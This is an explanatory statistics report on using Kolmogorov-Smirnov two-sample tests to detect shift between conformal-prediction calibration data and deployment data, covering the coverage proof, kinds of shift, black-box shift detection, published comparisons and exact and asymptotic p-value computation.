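# Using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to detect shift between calibration and deployment data, and what a significant result means for prediction guarantees

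## What the prediction guarantee promises and what a two-sample test asks

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that put a range or set of answers around a model's prediction and guarantee how often that set contains the truth. Suppose a courier company's model predicts a delivery time of 34 minutes. A conformal predictor turns this into an interval, say 25 to 43 minutes, whose width comes from the model's errors on past deliveries outside its training data. The guarantee holds for any model, accurate or not, and any data distribution, but it requires, roughly speaking, that new cases come from the same source as the cases that set the width. That condition can fail once the model is in use, because customers, traffic and instruments all change.

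The two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test (KS test) is a common way to check the condition. It measures how far apart the distributions of two collections of numbers are, one from when the company set the interval width and the other from when the intervals are used. A significant result is evidence that the distribution has changed, but it doesn't show whether the intervals still contain the truth as often as promised.

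### Split conformal prediction

The most widely used version of the method is split conformal prediction. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (Lei, G'Sell and colleagues, 2016) gives a short algorithm for regression, where the outcome is a number. The courier company, which has records of how long past deliveries took, would apply it as follows.

1. Split the records at random into two parts and fit the model f on the first part only. The inputs X are things like distance, hour and weather; the outcome Y is the delivery time in minutes.
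2. The second part, with n deliveries, is the calibration set. For each delivery in it compute the absolute residual Sᵢ = |Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ)|. This is the nonconformity score, a number that is large when the outcome fits the prediction badly.
3. Choose a miscoverage rate α, for instance 0.1, and sort the scores. The score threshold q is the k-th smallest of them, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.
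4. For a new delivery with inputs X, report the interval from f(X) − q to f(X) + q.

With n = 1,000 and α = 0.1, (n+1)(1−α) is 900.9, so the threshold is the 901st smallest error. If that error is 9 minutes, every interval is the prediction plus or minus 9 minutes.

The split matters because a model usually fits its own training data too closely. Lei and colleagues warn that intervals built from training residuals can therefore fall far short of the target coverage. The n+1 in the formula accounts for the new case and makes a visible difference only in small samples. With 8 calibration points and α = 0.1, k is 9, but there are only 8 scores. By convention the threshold is then infinite, so the guarantee still holds, but the interval is useless because it contains every possible outcome.

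The same four steps work with other scores. Dividing the residual by an estimate of the local noise gives wider intervals for harder inputs. For classification, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) uses one minus the probability that the model assigned to the true class as the score. The prediction set then contains every class whose score is at or below the threshold.

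### Why the interval covers

The guarantee assumes that the data are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same when their order is permuted. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool, even though they are not independent. Exchangeable cases all have the same marginal distribution, however they depend on each other.

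Let S₍ₙ₊₁₎ = |Y₍ₙ₊₁₎ − f(X₍ₙ₊₁₎)| be the score of the next delivery, which the company cannot compute until the parcel arrives. The model f came from other records, so one can treat it as a fixed function here. If the n calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, their n+1 scores are exchangeable too. Assume for the moment that no two scores tie. The new score is then equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to n+1, since nothing marks it out from the others. It lies at or below the k-th smallest calibration score exactly when its rank is at most k, so

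P(S₍ₙ₊₁₎ ≤ q) = k/(n+1) = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1) ≥ 1 − α.

The true delivery time lies in the interval exactly when S₍ₙ₊₁₎ ≤ q, which completes the proof. If k exceeds n, the threshold is infinite and coverage is certain. The lower bound still holds when scores are tied, because a new score equal to the threshold counts as covered. Without ties, coverage also exceeds the target by at most 1/(n+1), a bound Lei and colleagues added to the older result. For n = 1,000 and α = 0.1, the coverage is 901/1,001, or 90.01%.

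The argument uses exchangeability only to show that the new score's rank is uniform. If deliveries start to run later than the model predicts, new scores will tend to rank high, and k/(n+1) is no longer the right probability. The rank can also stop being uniform when the data distribution has not changed. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) includes an exercise in which an analyst has two fitted models and keeps the one with the smaller error on the calibration set. The chosen model's calibration residuals are then small partly because of the selection, in which the next case played no part, so the guarantee no longer holds. To keep the guarantee, the calibration set must not be used in any decision about the model.

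### An average, for cases and for calibration draws

Coverage here is the probability that the true outcome lies in the prediction set, averaged over the random draw of both the new case and the company's calibration set. Statisticians call this marginal coverage. Coverage can be lower than this average for a particular calibration set or type of case.

Marginal coverage is an average over new cases, so it can hold even when the prediction sets fail for a whole group. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B, with prediction sets that always contain the truth for A and never for B. Marginal coverage is the promised 90%, although every prediction set for group B is wrong. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts how a patient will respond to a blood-pressure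 drug. Her intervals could have 95% coverage overall and still fail for every patient under 25, provided that coverage for older patients is high enough above 95%.

Ideally, 1 − α coverage would hold for each individual input, but this cannot be guaranteed usefully without assumptions on the distribution. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) proves a version of an earlier result by Lei and Wasserman that when inputs vary continuously, any regression method with this guarantee must produce infinitely long intervals most of the time. Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of the population. A crude way to meet it is to require 99.5% marginal coverage, because even if the 0.5% error all fell within a tenth of the population, the error rate there would be at most 5%. Their main theorem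 shows that no method does essentially better. A practical alternative is to choose the groups beforehand and give each its own threshold, as Vovk does with categories such as spam and legitimate email.

Now take the calibration draws. A company normally calibrates once and then uses one threshold for months, so the coverage it cares about is the coverage of that threshold. Write F for the distribution function of the scores. The long-run coverage of a fixed threshold q is F(q), and q is the k-th smallest of n random scores. If the scores are independent draws from a continuous distribution, the values F(Sᵢ) are uniform between 0 and 1, and the k-th smallest of n independent uniform numbers follows a known law:

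F(q) ~ Beta(k, n+1−k).

Its mean is k/(n+1), the marginal coverage from the proof above. For n = 1,000 and α = 0.1, the distribution is Beta(901, 100), with a standard deviation of about 0.0095. Angelopoulos and Bates say the coverage of a single threshold is typically between 0.88 and 0.92 at this size, and they consider 1,000 calibration points enough for most purposes. The standard deviation shrinks with the square root of n, from about 0.03 with 100 points to 0.003 with 10,000.

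The probability that coverage is at or below 1 − α − Δ is at most exp(−2nΔ²). This bound is loose. For n = 1,000 and Δ = 0.03 it gives 17%, while the Beta law gives less than 0.2%. A company that wants a lower risk of poor coverage can raise the threshold slightly. Under the Beta law, using the 913th smallest score instead of the 901st reduces the probability that true coverage is below 90% to less than one in ten.

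All of this requires independent draws. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that exchangeability alone, though enough for marginal coverage, does not guarantee that the quantiles of the calibration scores approach the true ones. Under the Beta law, a predictor with a 90% target may have a true coverage of 89% without any shift, simply because its calibration set was mildly unlucky. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) builds on this idea by measuring departures from independent, identically distributed data against the Beta distribution.

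### Three kinds of shift

Each case consists of inputs X and an outcome Y. A shift is any change in their joint distribution between calibration and deployment. Three special kinds of shift have their own names.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while the distribution of outcomes given inputs does not. For example, if the courier company opens a branch in the suburbs, long trips become more common, but an eight-kilometre trip in the rain takes as long as before. Marginal coverage can still change, because it is an average over inputs. In the two-group example, if group B's share grew from 10% to 30%, coverage would drop from 90% to 70% even though nothing had changed for any individual.

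In classification, label shift means that the frequencies of the classes change while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. When influenza season starts, a larger share of a clinic's patients has influenza, but those patients have the same symptoms as influenza patients in any other month. The overall mix of symptoms also changes, and a fever now points to influenza more strongly than it did in summer.

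Conditional shift is a change in the distribution of outcomes given inputs. For example, when a bridge closes for repairs, deliveries take 15 minutes longer, even though the orders, addresses and weather look the same as before.

Real shifts often combine these three kinds. A snowstorm changes both which orders come in and how long each one takes. Any of the three breaks exchangeability between the calibration set and the new cases, so the proof above no longer applies. Coverage does not necessarily fall, though, and a shift towards easy cases can even raise it.

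### The two-sample test

Split conformal prediction already contains a small two-sample test, which compares one new case with the n calibration cases. For each candidate outcome y, the test computes the new case's score, counts the calibration scores that are at least as large, adds one to the count, and divides by n+1. The result is small when y would make the new case look unusual among the calibration cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the prediction set consists of exactly the outcomes y for which this number exceeds α.

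A two-sample test compares the calibration set with a whole deployment sample, m cases collected where the model is in use. Its null hypothesis is that both come from the same distribution. The analyst first picks a test statistic, a number that grows as the samples look less alike. For the KS test, it is the largest vertical distance between the two samples' cumulative curves. The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true.

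For example, suppose there are four calibration scores and four deployment scores, and every deployment score is larger than every calibration score. If all eight came from one distribution, each of the 70 ways to divide them into two groups of four would be equally likely. Only two of these separate the groups completely, one with the deployment scores all higher and one with them all lower. Only these two produce a KS statistic as large as the observed one, so the p-value is 2/70, about 0.03. Tests that reshuffle data this way are called permutation tests, and their validity depends on exchangeability, as does the coverage proof.

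The significance level γ is the false-alarm rate that the analyst accepts in advance. She rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is at most γ, so the probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis is at most γ. The four-against-four example leads to rejection at γ = 0.05 but not at γ = 0.01. The choice of γ is independent of the miscoverage rate α, so a company can use 90% intervals and test for shift at γ = 0.01. The two rates are easy to confuse because Vovk and others use "significance level" for the miscoverage rate of the prediction sets.

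Power is the probability that the test rejects when a given shift is present. The analyst sets γ directly, but power depends on the size and shape of the shift and on both sample sizes, so it has to be stated for a specific shift. If a test would detect a uniform delay of five minutes in 80 out of 100 repetitions, its power against that delay is 0.8. Its power against a delay of one minute might be barely above γ.

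The null hypothesis of a two-sample test is also weaker than exchangeability. Exchangeable cases share one distribution, so good evidence of two distributions is evidence against exchangeability. But cases can share a distribution without being exchangeable. Daily temperatures in two successive years can have nearly the same distribution, yet they are not exchangeable because each day strongly resembles the one before it. A test that pools each year's values and ignores their order cannot detect this dependence.

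### Two meanings of "calibration"

In this report, "calibration" data are the labelled data used to set the score threshold. Vovk explains that the calibration set gets its name because it is used to translate raw scores into something like a scale of probabilities. People use the wrong KS test when they confuse this with another meaning of calibration in machine learning. In that other sense, a classifier is "well calibrated" if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, it rains on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain.

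Single-sample KS-type tests can check that second property. The Python library MAPIE includes one, which *Testing for calibration in binary classification settings*, from MAPIE, demonstrates on 2,000 simulated cases. The function sorts the cases by predicted probability, adds up the differences between labels and predictions, and compares the largest excursion of the running sum with what a random walk would produce. The correct probabilities gave a p-value close to 1, and two distorted versions gave very small p-values.

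A test of a classifier's predicted probabilities has the null hypothesis that they are correct, and it uses no second sample from a later time. A classifier can fail this test badly and still have valid conformal prediction sets, because the coverage proof doesn't assume correct probabilities. It can also pass on last year's data and be used on a very different population today.

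## Choosing what to compare: inputs, model predictions or nonconformity scores

The KS test works on one number per case, so the analyst must choose between inputs, model predictions and nonconformity scores. One set of values should come from the calibration set and the other from the deployment sample. Training data are a poor substitute for the calibration set because the model has already fitted them, so its predictions and errors on new cases would look different even without a shift.

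### What each comparison can detect

The courier company has the inputs as soon as an order comes in, and comparing them requires no labels. Inputs usually fill several columns, such as distance, hour and rainfall, but the KS test handles one column at a time. Separate tests can't detect a change in the relationship between columns, such as rain coinciding with rush hour more often while each stays as common as before.

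The choice of columns also affects the result. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) ran KS tests on 11 columns of a 137.5-million-row table from the online retailer Trendyol, after planting artificial shifts in part of it. The tests rejected at every position, with or without a planted shift, because a set of identifier-like columns had different values in the reference rows and the later rows. Order numbers and timestamps behave the same way, so an analyst should leave out all such columns.

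Predictions need no labels either, and a regression model reduces all its input columns to one number. If the model f stays the same, the distribution of its predictions can change only if the distribution of inputs has changed. But the inputs can also shift without changing the distribution of predictions, because many different inputs share a prediction. For example, if long trips on empty roads replace short trips in heavy traffic, the distribution of predicted travel times may stay the same.

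Neither comparison can detect a purely conditional shift. When the bridge closes, only the actual delivery times change, and neither test uses them. Pullu and colleagues demonstrated this on 20 simulated data streams from five families, in which the inputs keep their distribution while the rule linking inputs to classes changes. Single-column tests missed the change in four families and detected it in the fifth only because the simulator had accidentally rescaled a column. With the class label added as a column, KS tests detected the change in two of those four families. They still missed it in the other two, where tests on all columns jointly detected it.

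Labels therefore help most when the tested quantity combines them with the inputs, as a nonconformity score does. Most such scores cannot be computed until the outcome is known. A courier learns the true delivery time within the hour, but a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults. A few scores, such as the distance of an input from earlier inputs, need no labels, but they cannot detect conditional shift because they do not involve the outcome.

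Scores are also directly linked to the guarantee. With the score threshold fixed at q, marginal coverage in deployment is G(q), where G is the distribution function of the deployment scores. If the score distribution stays the same, so does marginal coverage, even if the inputs have shifted.

| What the analyst compares | Labels needed in deployment | Covariate shift | Label shift | Conditional shift |
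|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | No | Detectable if it alters a tested column | Detectable if the classes differ in a tested column | Not detectable on its own |
| Predictions | No | Detectable if it alters the model's outputs | Detectable if the outputs distinguish the classes | Not detectable on its own |
| Nonconformity scores | Usually | Detectable if it alters the distribution of scores | Detectable if scores differ between classes | Detectable if it alters the distribution of scores |

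A test on all the scores together can still miss a change in coverage within a group. Suppose half the deliveries go to the north of the city, where errors are small, and half to the south, where they are large. If roadworks swap the two error distributions, the overall score distribution doesn't change and marginal coverage stays at 90%, but coverage in the north falls. A company that cares about coverage in each district has to test each district's scores separately.

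### A regression example

Suppose a model predicts the temperature at a weather station from readings at other stations. On the calibration set, its residuals are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 °C. The 90% quantile of the absolute residual is then 1.645 °C, so with a large calibration set, each interval is the prediction plus or minus about 1.645 °C.

Now the station's thermometer starts to wear out, and the standard deviation of the residuals rises to 1.5 °C. The other stations are unaffected, so inputs and predictions keep their distributions. A KS test on either will reject only at its false-alarm rate, however many cases the analyst collects. With Z for a standard Gaussian variable, coverage is now

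P(|1.5 Z| ≤ 1.645) = P(|Z| ≤ 1.097) ≈ 0.73.

The intervals miss 27% of the time instead of 10%. A test on the absolute residuals can detect this because the KS distance between their old and new distributions is about 0.19.

In a second scenario, the thermometer works well, but winter arrives and the predictions fall by ten degrees on average. The residuals keep the same distribution, so coverage is still 90%. With a few hundred cases in each sample, a test on either the predictions or the inputs will almost certainly reject anyway.

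Even a rejection on the scores doesn't show whether coverage rose or fell. If the station installs a better thermometer and the standard deviation drops to 0.7 °C, the score distribution changes and the test can reject, but coverage rises to about 98%.

The analyst must also choose between absolute and signed residuals. For the worn thermometer, the KS distance is only about 0.10 for signed residuals, half that for absolute ones, because the extra spread is split between the two tails. Signed residuals are better at revealing a bias. If the thermometer starts to read half a degree too high, the KS distance is about 0.20 for signed residuals and 0.06 for absolute ones, while coverage falls to about 86%. Absolute residuals are the scores behind these intervals, so their distribution determines coverage, but signed residuals are more useful for finding out what went wrong.

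### Black-box shift detection

In classification, testing predictions is better justified if the shift is a label shift. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) give the example of a pneumonia classifier deployed at a clinic in August. For months it predicts pneumonia for about 0.1% of patients, the same share as in its training data. In January it predicts pneumonia for 5%. Since the classifier is the same, the patients must have changed. Lipton and colleagues showed when such a change in outputs reveals a change in the true class frequencies. They named the method black-box shift detection because it uses only the classifier's outputs.

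Write ŷ for the predicted class and y for the true class. Under label shift, patients with pneumonia have the same kinds of X-ray as before, so the classifier flags the same fraction of them. The same goes for every other class. The probability P(ŷ | y) of each prediction given the true class is therefore the same in both samples, and in deployment

P_dep(ŷ) = Σ_y P(ŷ | y) P_dep(y).

The probabilities P(ŷ | y) form the confusion matrix C, with one column for each true class and one row for each predicted class. The same equation holds for the calibration data. Subtracting one from the other gives

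change in output frequencies = C × change in class frequencies.

If the class frequencies stay the same, so do the output frequencies. The converse requires C to be invertible, so that any change in the class frequencies changes the output frequencies. It also requires that every class in deployment already occurred in the calibration data.

Suppose, for example, that a two-class classifier flags 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of the others. When 10% of patients have pneumonia, it flags 0.8 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 17% of patients. When 30% have pneumonia, the classifier flags 31%. The flagged share changes by 0.7 points for every point of change in prevalence. If the classifier instead flagged 10% of both groups, it would flag 10% of all patients at any prevalence. The two columns of C would be identical, so C would not be invertible. With more classes, some shifts may be detectable and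 others not. A classifier that cannot distinguish viral from bacterial pneumonia gives the same outputs when one replaces the other.

Neither the classifier's predictions nor its probabilities have to be accurate, but a weak classifier needs more data. If it flagged 15% of pneumonia patients and 10% of the others, a rise in pneumonia from 10% to 30% would increase the flagged share by only one percentage point. Lipton and colleagues suggest choosing the classifier whose confusion matrix has the largest minimum singular value, which measures how far the matrix is from being non-invertible. An analyst can compute this value from labelled calibration data alone. If the classifier never predicts some class, she can use the predicted probabilities instead of the predicted class, or merge classes.

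One experiment removed some of the fives from one sample of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and applied the KS test to a small neural network's predictions. With no shift, the p-values were uniform, as they should be. With half the fives missing, the KS test had more power than a kernel test on the images, and its power grew as the network trained longer.

The "if and only if" applies only to label shift. For other shifts, Lipton and colleagues prove only that if the input distribution stays the same, so does the output distribution. A changed output distribution is always evidence that the inputs have changed, but it doesn't identify the kind of shift, and unchanged outputs don't rule out a shift.

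Confirming a label shift also does not show whether coverage has changed. Marginal coverage is the average of the coverage in each class, weighted by how common the class is, and label shift changes only the weights, as in the earlier example of groups A and B. Marginal coverage falls if the prediction sets cover the newly common class less often than the others, and it stays the same if they cover every class equally often.

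### One KS test per class

Predicted classes are awkward for the KS test because they have many ties, which the next section deals with, and because the KS statistic depends on the arbitrary order of the class numbers. The usual procedure uses the softmax outputs, the probabilities a classifier assigns to its K classes. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) combined them with KS tests as follows.

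1. Run the classifier on the calibration inputs and on the deployment inputs, and keep all K probabilities for each case.
2. For each class, run a two-sample KS test that compares the n calibration probabilities of that class with the m deployment probabilities.
3. Take the smallest of the K p-values. Report a shift if it is below γ/K.

The division by K is the Bonferroni correction. Ten independent tests at γ = 0.05 would raise at least one false alarm with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, about 40%. If each test uses γ/K, the probability of at least one false rejection is at most K × γ/K = γ. This bound holds under any dependence between the tests, and the tests here are dependent because the K probabilities of each case sum to one. With ten classes and γ = 0.05, the procedure reports a shift only if at least one class has a p-value below 0.005.

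The correction reduces power when the tests overlap. With two classes, the second probability is one minus the first, so both tests give the same p-value. Dividing γ by two then halves the false-alarm rate unnecessarily, so it is better to run a single test at level γ.

Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt (2021), in *Ensembling Shift Detectors*, propose a more general remedy. They split the original data at random 100 times, run the whole procedure on each split, and use the 5% quantile of the resulting p-values as the cutoff. On their two-class datasets the average cutoff was 0.089, compared with 0.025 under Bonferroni. This average exceeds 0.05, perhaps because they used random forests, whose probabilities often tie. The analyst needs enough spare pre-shift data to make the splits, but has to compute the cutoff only once for each dataset and sample size.

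### The "Failing Loudly" experiments

Lipton and colleagues had proved their result for label shift, and Rabanser and colleagues tested how well the approach works for shifts in general. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and simulated ten kinds of shift. These included three strengths of Gaussian noise, three strengths of rotation, translation and zoom, adversarial changes designed to fool a classifier, and the removal of images from one class. Most shifts affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images. The team repeated each test on five random splits with 10 to 10,000 deployment images, always at γ = 0.05.

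The study compared several ways to reduce an image to fewer numbers before testing. It also compared KS tests with two alternatives. One was a kernel test called maximum mean discrepancy, which compares all the numbers jointly. The other was a domain classifier, a model trained to tell calibration images from deployment images. If the classifier does better than chance on images held back from its training, the two samples differ. The detection rates below are averaged over all simulated shifts.

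| Method | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on softmax outputs | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS tests on raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Chi-squared test on predicted classes | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Domain classifier | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Kernel test on outputs of an untrained autoencoder | 43% | 61% | Not run |

KS tests on softmax outputs did best at all three sizes, so a classifier already in use can also serve as a shift detector with little extra work. The kernel test needs far more computation on large samples, which is why its tests stopped at 1,000 images.

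The 79% depends on which shifts the researchers chose to simulate, so it is not the power against any particular one. With 10,000 images, the softmax test detected the weakest noise in 10% of trials and the strongest noise in all of them. When the deployment sample contained only zeros, some of which were also distorted, 20 images were enough to detect the shift. The only pure label shift, which removed images of one class, was among the hardest to detect, with a detection rate of 7% with 100 images and 70% with 10,000. The theory guarantees that such a shift changes the outputs, but the change can be tiny. Removing a tenth of the zeros from a balanced set of ten digits lowers their share from 10% to 9.1%.

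Rabanser and colleagues also examined whether the detected shifts were harmful. They took the images that the domain classifier most confidently assigned to the deployment sample and used their true labels to measure the original classifier's accuracy on them. They found that two shifts were real but harmless.

The first was in MNIST itself, where the tests detected a shift between the official training and test sets, which are supposed to come from the same source. Many of the images that stood out were sixes. On average, the sixes lean slightly to the right in the training set and are more open and centred in the test set. A KS test on the pixels of the sixes gave p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the Bonferroni cutoff of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ for 784 pixels. The difference is barely visible, and the check found no harm to the classifier.

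For the second, the team used COIL-100, which contains photographs of 100 objects from all sides. The original sample had the views from 0° to 175°, and the deployment sample had those from 180° to 355°. The tests clearly detected the difference and found none when the team shuffled the angles at random. The classifier was as accurate on the unseen side of the objects as on the original views.

"Harmless" here refers to accuracy, since the study did not involve conformal prediction sets. A classifier can keep its accuracy while its probabilities for the true class change, and the nonconformity scores change with them. Still, the p-value was 10⁻¹⁰ for a difference that had no practical effect on the classifier.

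### Later comparisons

Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt later qualified this ranking with a similar comparison on 21 tabular datasets, using random forest classifiers. With 1,000 cases, KS tests on the input columns gave the right answer in 69% of scenarios and KS tests on softmax outputs in 54%. Tests on softmax outputs did better when the class frequencies changed. When part of the largest class was removed, they detected 23% of shifts, compared with 11% for tests on inputs. Tests on inputs did much better when the selection of cases depended on their features. In one such scenario, they detected every shift, while tests on softmax outputs detected 44%.

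The reversal probably occurs partly because a single column in a table, such as income or age, carries much more information than a single pixel. Each classifier also had only 1,000 training cases, and the softmax test lost power when Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt degraded a classifier by randomising some of its predictions. The best method in their comparison tested both inputs and outputs, set its cutoff from random splits, and reached 75% with 1,000 cases. It is a sensible default for tabular data when labels are missing.

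For images, softmax outputs have remained competitive. Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, tested detectors on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their own detector performed best overall, and KS tests on softmax outputs came second. With ResNet50, a standard network, the softmax test ranked a shifted window of images above an unshifted one 89% of the time with 100 images and 99% with 500. But in a simulated run with a million reference images, the softmax test took 95 seconds per decision, while their detector took less than a millisecond. Their detector monitors "coverage", which in this paper means the share of inputs on which a model is confident enough to answer and is unrelated to the coverage of prediction sets.

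Pullu and colleagues repeated part of the "Failing Loudly" experiments in 2026. Their detection rates differed from the originals by 3 to 5 percentage points on average. They reran the kernel test and the KS tests on raw pixels and random projections, but not the softmax test. Their work therefore supports the original measurements in general but does not confirm the figures of 47%, 70% and 79%. In their rerun, KS tests on raw pixels detected none of the adversarial shifts on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 images. Adversarial changes are designed to alter the classifier's predictions, but they are too small to alter the distribution of individual pixels much.

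Recent systems often run the KS test alongside other detectors. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) applies it to a classifier's output scores and adds a kernel test on embeddings, the network's internal representation of each input. The kernel test can detect a shift that changes the distribution of the embeddings but not that of the output scores. The comparison methods in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) include black-box shift detection and a KS test on each input's distance from the training data, which is calculated with less weight on uninformative features.

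The 2026 comparison most relevant to prediction guarantees, *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026), separates harmful shifts from benign ones. It covers 14 datasets and two models for tabular data that take a labelled table as a prompt and predict without further training. A shift counted as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points, which gave seven harmful shifts and seven benign ones. Each detector received batches of 128 cases and had a threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate when there is no shift.

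Black-box shift detection on softmax outputs raised an alarm for 61% to 100% of batches on the harmful datasets and 24% to 100% on the benign ones. On Adult, a benign dataset on personal income, it raised an alarm for every batch even though the model's accuracy was 9.4 points higher after the shift. The alarms on the benign datasets were correct rejections of the two-sample test's null hypothesis, since the distributions had changed. They count as false alarms only if the test is used to check the model's performance.

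Nguyen and colleagues proposed their own detector, one of the tests for harmful shift covered in a later section, and it too raised frequent alarms on some benign datasets. Their explanation applies to label-free monitoring more widely. Under covariate shift, accuracy changes only to the extent that cases move into or out of the regions where the model makes mistakes. A monitor without labels can't locate those regions, so it also responds to movement elsewhere. The same reasoning applies to coverage, with mistakes replaced by cases whose true labels fall outside their prediction sets. An alarm from inputs or predictions is therefore a good reason to collect labels and compute the nonconformity scores.

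## Computing the statistic and its p-value

Suppose the courier company has decided to compare nonconformity scores. The arithmetic would be the same for an input column or for predictions. For any value s, let F̂(s) be the fraction of the n calibration scores at or below s, and let Ĝ(s) be the same fraction for the m deployment scores. These are the two empirical distribution functions. Each is a staircase that climbs from 0 to 1, by 1/n at every calibration score or by 1/m at every deployment score. The KS statistic is the largest vertical gap between them:

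D = max over s of |F̂(s) − Ĝ(s)|.

The gap can change only at an observed score, so checking those n+m values is enough. For example, suppose the calibration scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, and the deployment scores are 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.1 and 1.3.

| Score | Sample | F̂ | Ĝ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Calibration | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | Calibration | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | Calibration | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
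| 0.5 | Deployment | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | Deployment | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | Calibration | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | Deployment | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | Calibration | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 1.1 | Deployment | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1.3 | Deployment | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The gap between F̂ and Ĝ is largest at 0.4, where F̂ is 0.6 and Ĝ is still 0, so D = 0.6. The samples are so small that even a gap this large has an exact two-sided p-value of about 0.36.

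### Where the p-value comes from

D depends only on the order of the calibration and deployment scores when they are sorted together. Taking the logarithm of every score, or applying any other increasing function, shifts the steps of the empirical distribution functions horizontally but doesn't change their heights. If all ten scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution, ties have probability zero and each of the 252 possible orders is equally likely. The distribution of D under the null hypothesis is therefore the same for any continuous score distribution, whether Gaussian or heavily skewed.

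The pooled scores, read from smallest to largest, define a walk that starts at zero and goes up one step for each calibration score and down one for each deployment score. The walk ends at zero, and its greatest distance from zero, divided by five, is D. In the example, the walk starts with three steps up and never gets farther from zero, so the p-value is the fraction of the 252 possible walks that reach +3 or −3.

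We can count them by reflection. If a walk reaches +3, flipping every step after its first arrival there makes it end at +6 instead of 0. Every ten-step walk that ends at +6 arises this way exactly once. Such a walk has eight steps up and two down, which gives 45 possibilities. By symmetry, another 45 walks reach −3. No walk can reach both and return to zero in ten steps, so the p-value is 90/252, or 0.357.

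With five scores in each sample, D can only be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, and the corresponding p-values are 1, 0.87, 0.36, 0.08 and 0.008. A test at γ = 0.05 so rejects only when every score in one sample is below every score in the other, and its actual false-alarm rate is 0.8%. The gaps between possible p-values become negligible in larger samples.

When the sample sizes differ, a computer can do the counting. Let C(i, j) be the fraction of orders of i calibration and j deployment scores in which the gap has already reached the observed D. It equals 1 wherever |i/n − j/m| ≥ D. At the remaining points it equals 0 if i or j is zero, and otherwise

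C(i, j) = i/(i+j) × C(i−1, j) + j/(i+j) × C(i, j−1).

The weights are the probabilities that the last score comes from the calibration set or the deployment sample, and C(n, m) is the p-value. Viehmann (2021) proposed this recursion in *Numerically more stable computation of the p-values for the two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* because the older method computes one minus the p-value and subtracts that from one, which loses very small p-values to rounding.

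For large samples there is a formula. The walk, suitably rescaled, approaches a Brownian bridge, a continuous random path that starts and ends at zero. Write x = D × √(nm/(n+m)). Smirnov showed that the p-value approaches

2 × [exp(−2x²) − exp(−8x²) + exp(−18x²) − …].

Setting this equal to 0.05 gives x = 1.358, so the test rejects at γ = 0.05 when

D > 1.358 × √((n+m)/(nm)).

At γ = 0.01 the constant is 1.628. At γ = 0.05, the critical value is 0.105 with 1,000 calibration scores and 200 deployment scores, and 0.061 with 1,000 of each. With 1,000 calibration scores, even unlimited deployment data would lower it only to 0.043, because the sampling error in the calibration scores would remain. An analyst who runs a one-sample KS test, treating the empirical distribution of the calibration scores as the true distribution, ignores this error. With equal sample sizes, her false-alarm rate would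 be above 30% at a nominal 5%.

In the worked example, the large-sample formula gives 0.33 instead of 0.36. Viehmann quotes a 1957 study by Hodges, who found the approximation highly inaccurate when one sample had 12 values and the other 13 to 18. Software packages switch to the approximation at different points. In Python, SciPy's *ks_2samp* attempts an exact calculation by default if both samples have fewer than 10,000 values. R's equivalent does so only if the product of the two sample sizes is below 10,000, according to R Documentation's *Kolmogorov-Smirnov Tests*. For 1,000 scores against 200, SciPy's p-value is therefore exact and R's is approximate.

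### One-sided versions

D is the same whether deployment scores are larger or smaller than calibration scores, but only larger scores can push outcomes above the score threshold. Two one-sided statistics keep the directions apart:

D⁺ = max over s of (F̂(s) − Ĝ(s)), and D⁻ = max over s of (Ĝ(s) − F̂(s)).

D⁺ is large when deployment scores tend to be larger than calibration scores, because Ĝ then rises later than F̂, and D⁻ is large when they tend to be smaller. In the example, D⁺ is 0.6 and D⁻ is 0. Only the walks that reach +3 count toward the p-value for D⁺, so it is 45/252, about 0.18. For large samples, this p-value is close to exp(−2x²), with D⁺ in place of D, and the constant in the critical value falls from 1.358 to 1.224.

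The analyst has to choose the direction before seeing the data, because picking whichever one looks worse raises the false-alarm rate to about twice γ. A large D⁺ means only that F̂ is well above Ĝ at some score, which may be far from the threshold.

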